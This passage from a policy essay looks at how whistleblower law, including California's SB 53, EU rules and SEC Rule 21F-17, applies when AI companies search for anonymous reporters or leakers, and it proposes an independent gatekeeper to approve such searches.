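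OpenAI's policy would give the author two more arguments, because it promises to respect anonymity and its definition of retaliation includes adverse action "intended to discourage you or others from raising concerns in good faith". But a chief executive can usually offer another motive, as Staley did when he said he wanted to protect a new colleague from an unfair attack.

The outcome might depend on the security officer ordered to search for the whistleblower. OpenAI prohibits retaliation against people who refuse to take part in misconduct, so an officer who refused because the search seemed to breach policy would have some protection. But the policy does not require the officer to refuse, check with compliance or inform the board. None of the texts requires a developer to report every attempt to identify an anonymous whistleblower, a duty British regulators imposed on Barclays after Staley's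 search.

### If a leak investigation found a protected report

Suppose instead that a news site describes the design of an unreleased model. The company's investigators search staff messages to find the source of the leak and discover that a researcher has reported the same model to California's attorney general.

SB 53 protects the researcher's report to the attorney general if she is a covered employee with reasonable cause to believe that the model poses a catastrophic risk. It would not protect her for giving the same facts to the news site. European law sometimes protects disclosures to the press, for instance when the authorities failed to act on an earlier report or when there is an imminent danger to the public. An investigator in the EU therefore cannot assume that whoever spoke to the news site has no legal protection.

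Neither SB 53 nor the US bill lists outside safety organizations among the recipients to whom an employee can safely report. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026, Representative Greg Casar said it looked as if the company was "firing whistleblowers", according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. OpenAI had reportedly accused the researchers of sharing information with such an organization, which they deny.

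These distinctions determine whom the company may punish, but they do not require its investigators to stop reading when they find the report to the attorney general, or to keep the researcher's name from her managers. A report to the SEC would be somewhat safer, because Rule 21F-17 forbids companies from impeding such reports, and the SEC applied it to HomeStreet's search for a whistleblower.

Suppose the company then dismisses the researcher for using an unapproved messaging app. The burden of proof under SB 53 favours her. She has to show only that her report probably contributed to the dismissal, not that it was the only reason. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons.

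But the company may be able to cite a real violation. OpenAI's policy, for example, lists media leaks and the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct. As in the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals, the best evidence of motive would be how the company treated colleagues who used the same app.

An anonymous reporter often struggles to prove that her employer knew the report was hers. If the company's investigators recorded what they found and when, the researcher could use those records to show that the company knew before it dismissed her, but none of the texts requires investigators to keep them.

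The separation between leak investigations and misconduct inquiries is especially weak at OpenAI. Its policy invites staff to report misconduct to Global Security Investigations, among others, and allows Security to lead the resulting inquiry. The people looking for a leaker may therefore also be authorized to read whistleblowers' reports. A company could reduce the risk by having someone outside the leak investigation remove any protected reports from the material before the investigators see it.

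### Would a ban protect thieves?

AI companies have a serious reason to oppose a ban on identifying anonymous reporters. OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections because they feared exposing trade secrets, according to The Information. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, executives justifiably fear that staff could release secrets "under the guise of whistleblowing". However, Anthropic openly supported SB 53, which includes whistleblower protections, and no individual AI company overtly opposed it.

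An engineer might copy the design of an unreleased model for a competitor, then send an anonymous safety report about the same model. The access log that could identify him as the thief could also identify him as the reporter. If the law banned every attempt to identify a reporter, he could argue that the company had no right to examine the log. Anyone planning a theft could get the same protection by sending a short safety report first.

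SB 53 protects reports to certain officials and managers, and the US bill protects only lawful acts, so neither would excuse selling a design to a competitor. The bill would also help companies keep their secrets by protecting employees who report poor security. But these points support only a ban on retaliation. A ban on searching for leakers would go further and would need an exception for cases like the engineer's.

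An independent gatekeeper, such as an outside lawyer or a retired judge whom the company's managers could not dismiss, could decide when the exception applies. The security team would have to present evidence of a theft, such as a large transfer of files or a stolen design in a competitor's hands, without relying on the anonymous report. The gatekeeper could then approve a search of particular logs for a particular period, check the results before the security team saw them, and withhold anything about the report that had no bearing on the theft.

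Staley would have failed this test, because he had no evidence of theft and wanted the author's name so he could show that the letter was malicious. The test would not protect the engineer, because the copied files are evidence against him whether or not he wrote a report.

Companies can fairly object that going through a gatekeeper takes time, and that a thief can send the idea behind a new model in one text message. But the security team could preserve the logs immediately without reading them, since that identifies nobody. It could also block a suspicious transfer in progress and explain why to the gatekeeper afterwards. These emergency powers should cover stopping the loss of files, and an unsigned letter that has already arrived is unlikely to require them.

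An honest reporter is harder to protect when very few people know the secret. If twelve people had access to the stolen design and one of them also wrote the anonymous report, a search for the thief might expose the reporter even if the gatekeeper properly approved the search. Approval would at least depend on the evidence of theft, and the gatekeeper could forbid the investigators from passing on what they learned about the report.

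The arrangement would also fail if the gatekeeper depended on the people asking for the search. Hewlett-Packard had lawyers involved throughout its search for the boardroom leaker, but one of them ran it and others relied on his assurances. A gatekeeper would need to see the evidence directly and be required to tell a regulator, or directors whom the report does not accuse, about every request, including those refused.
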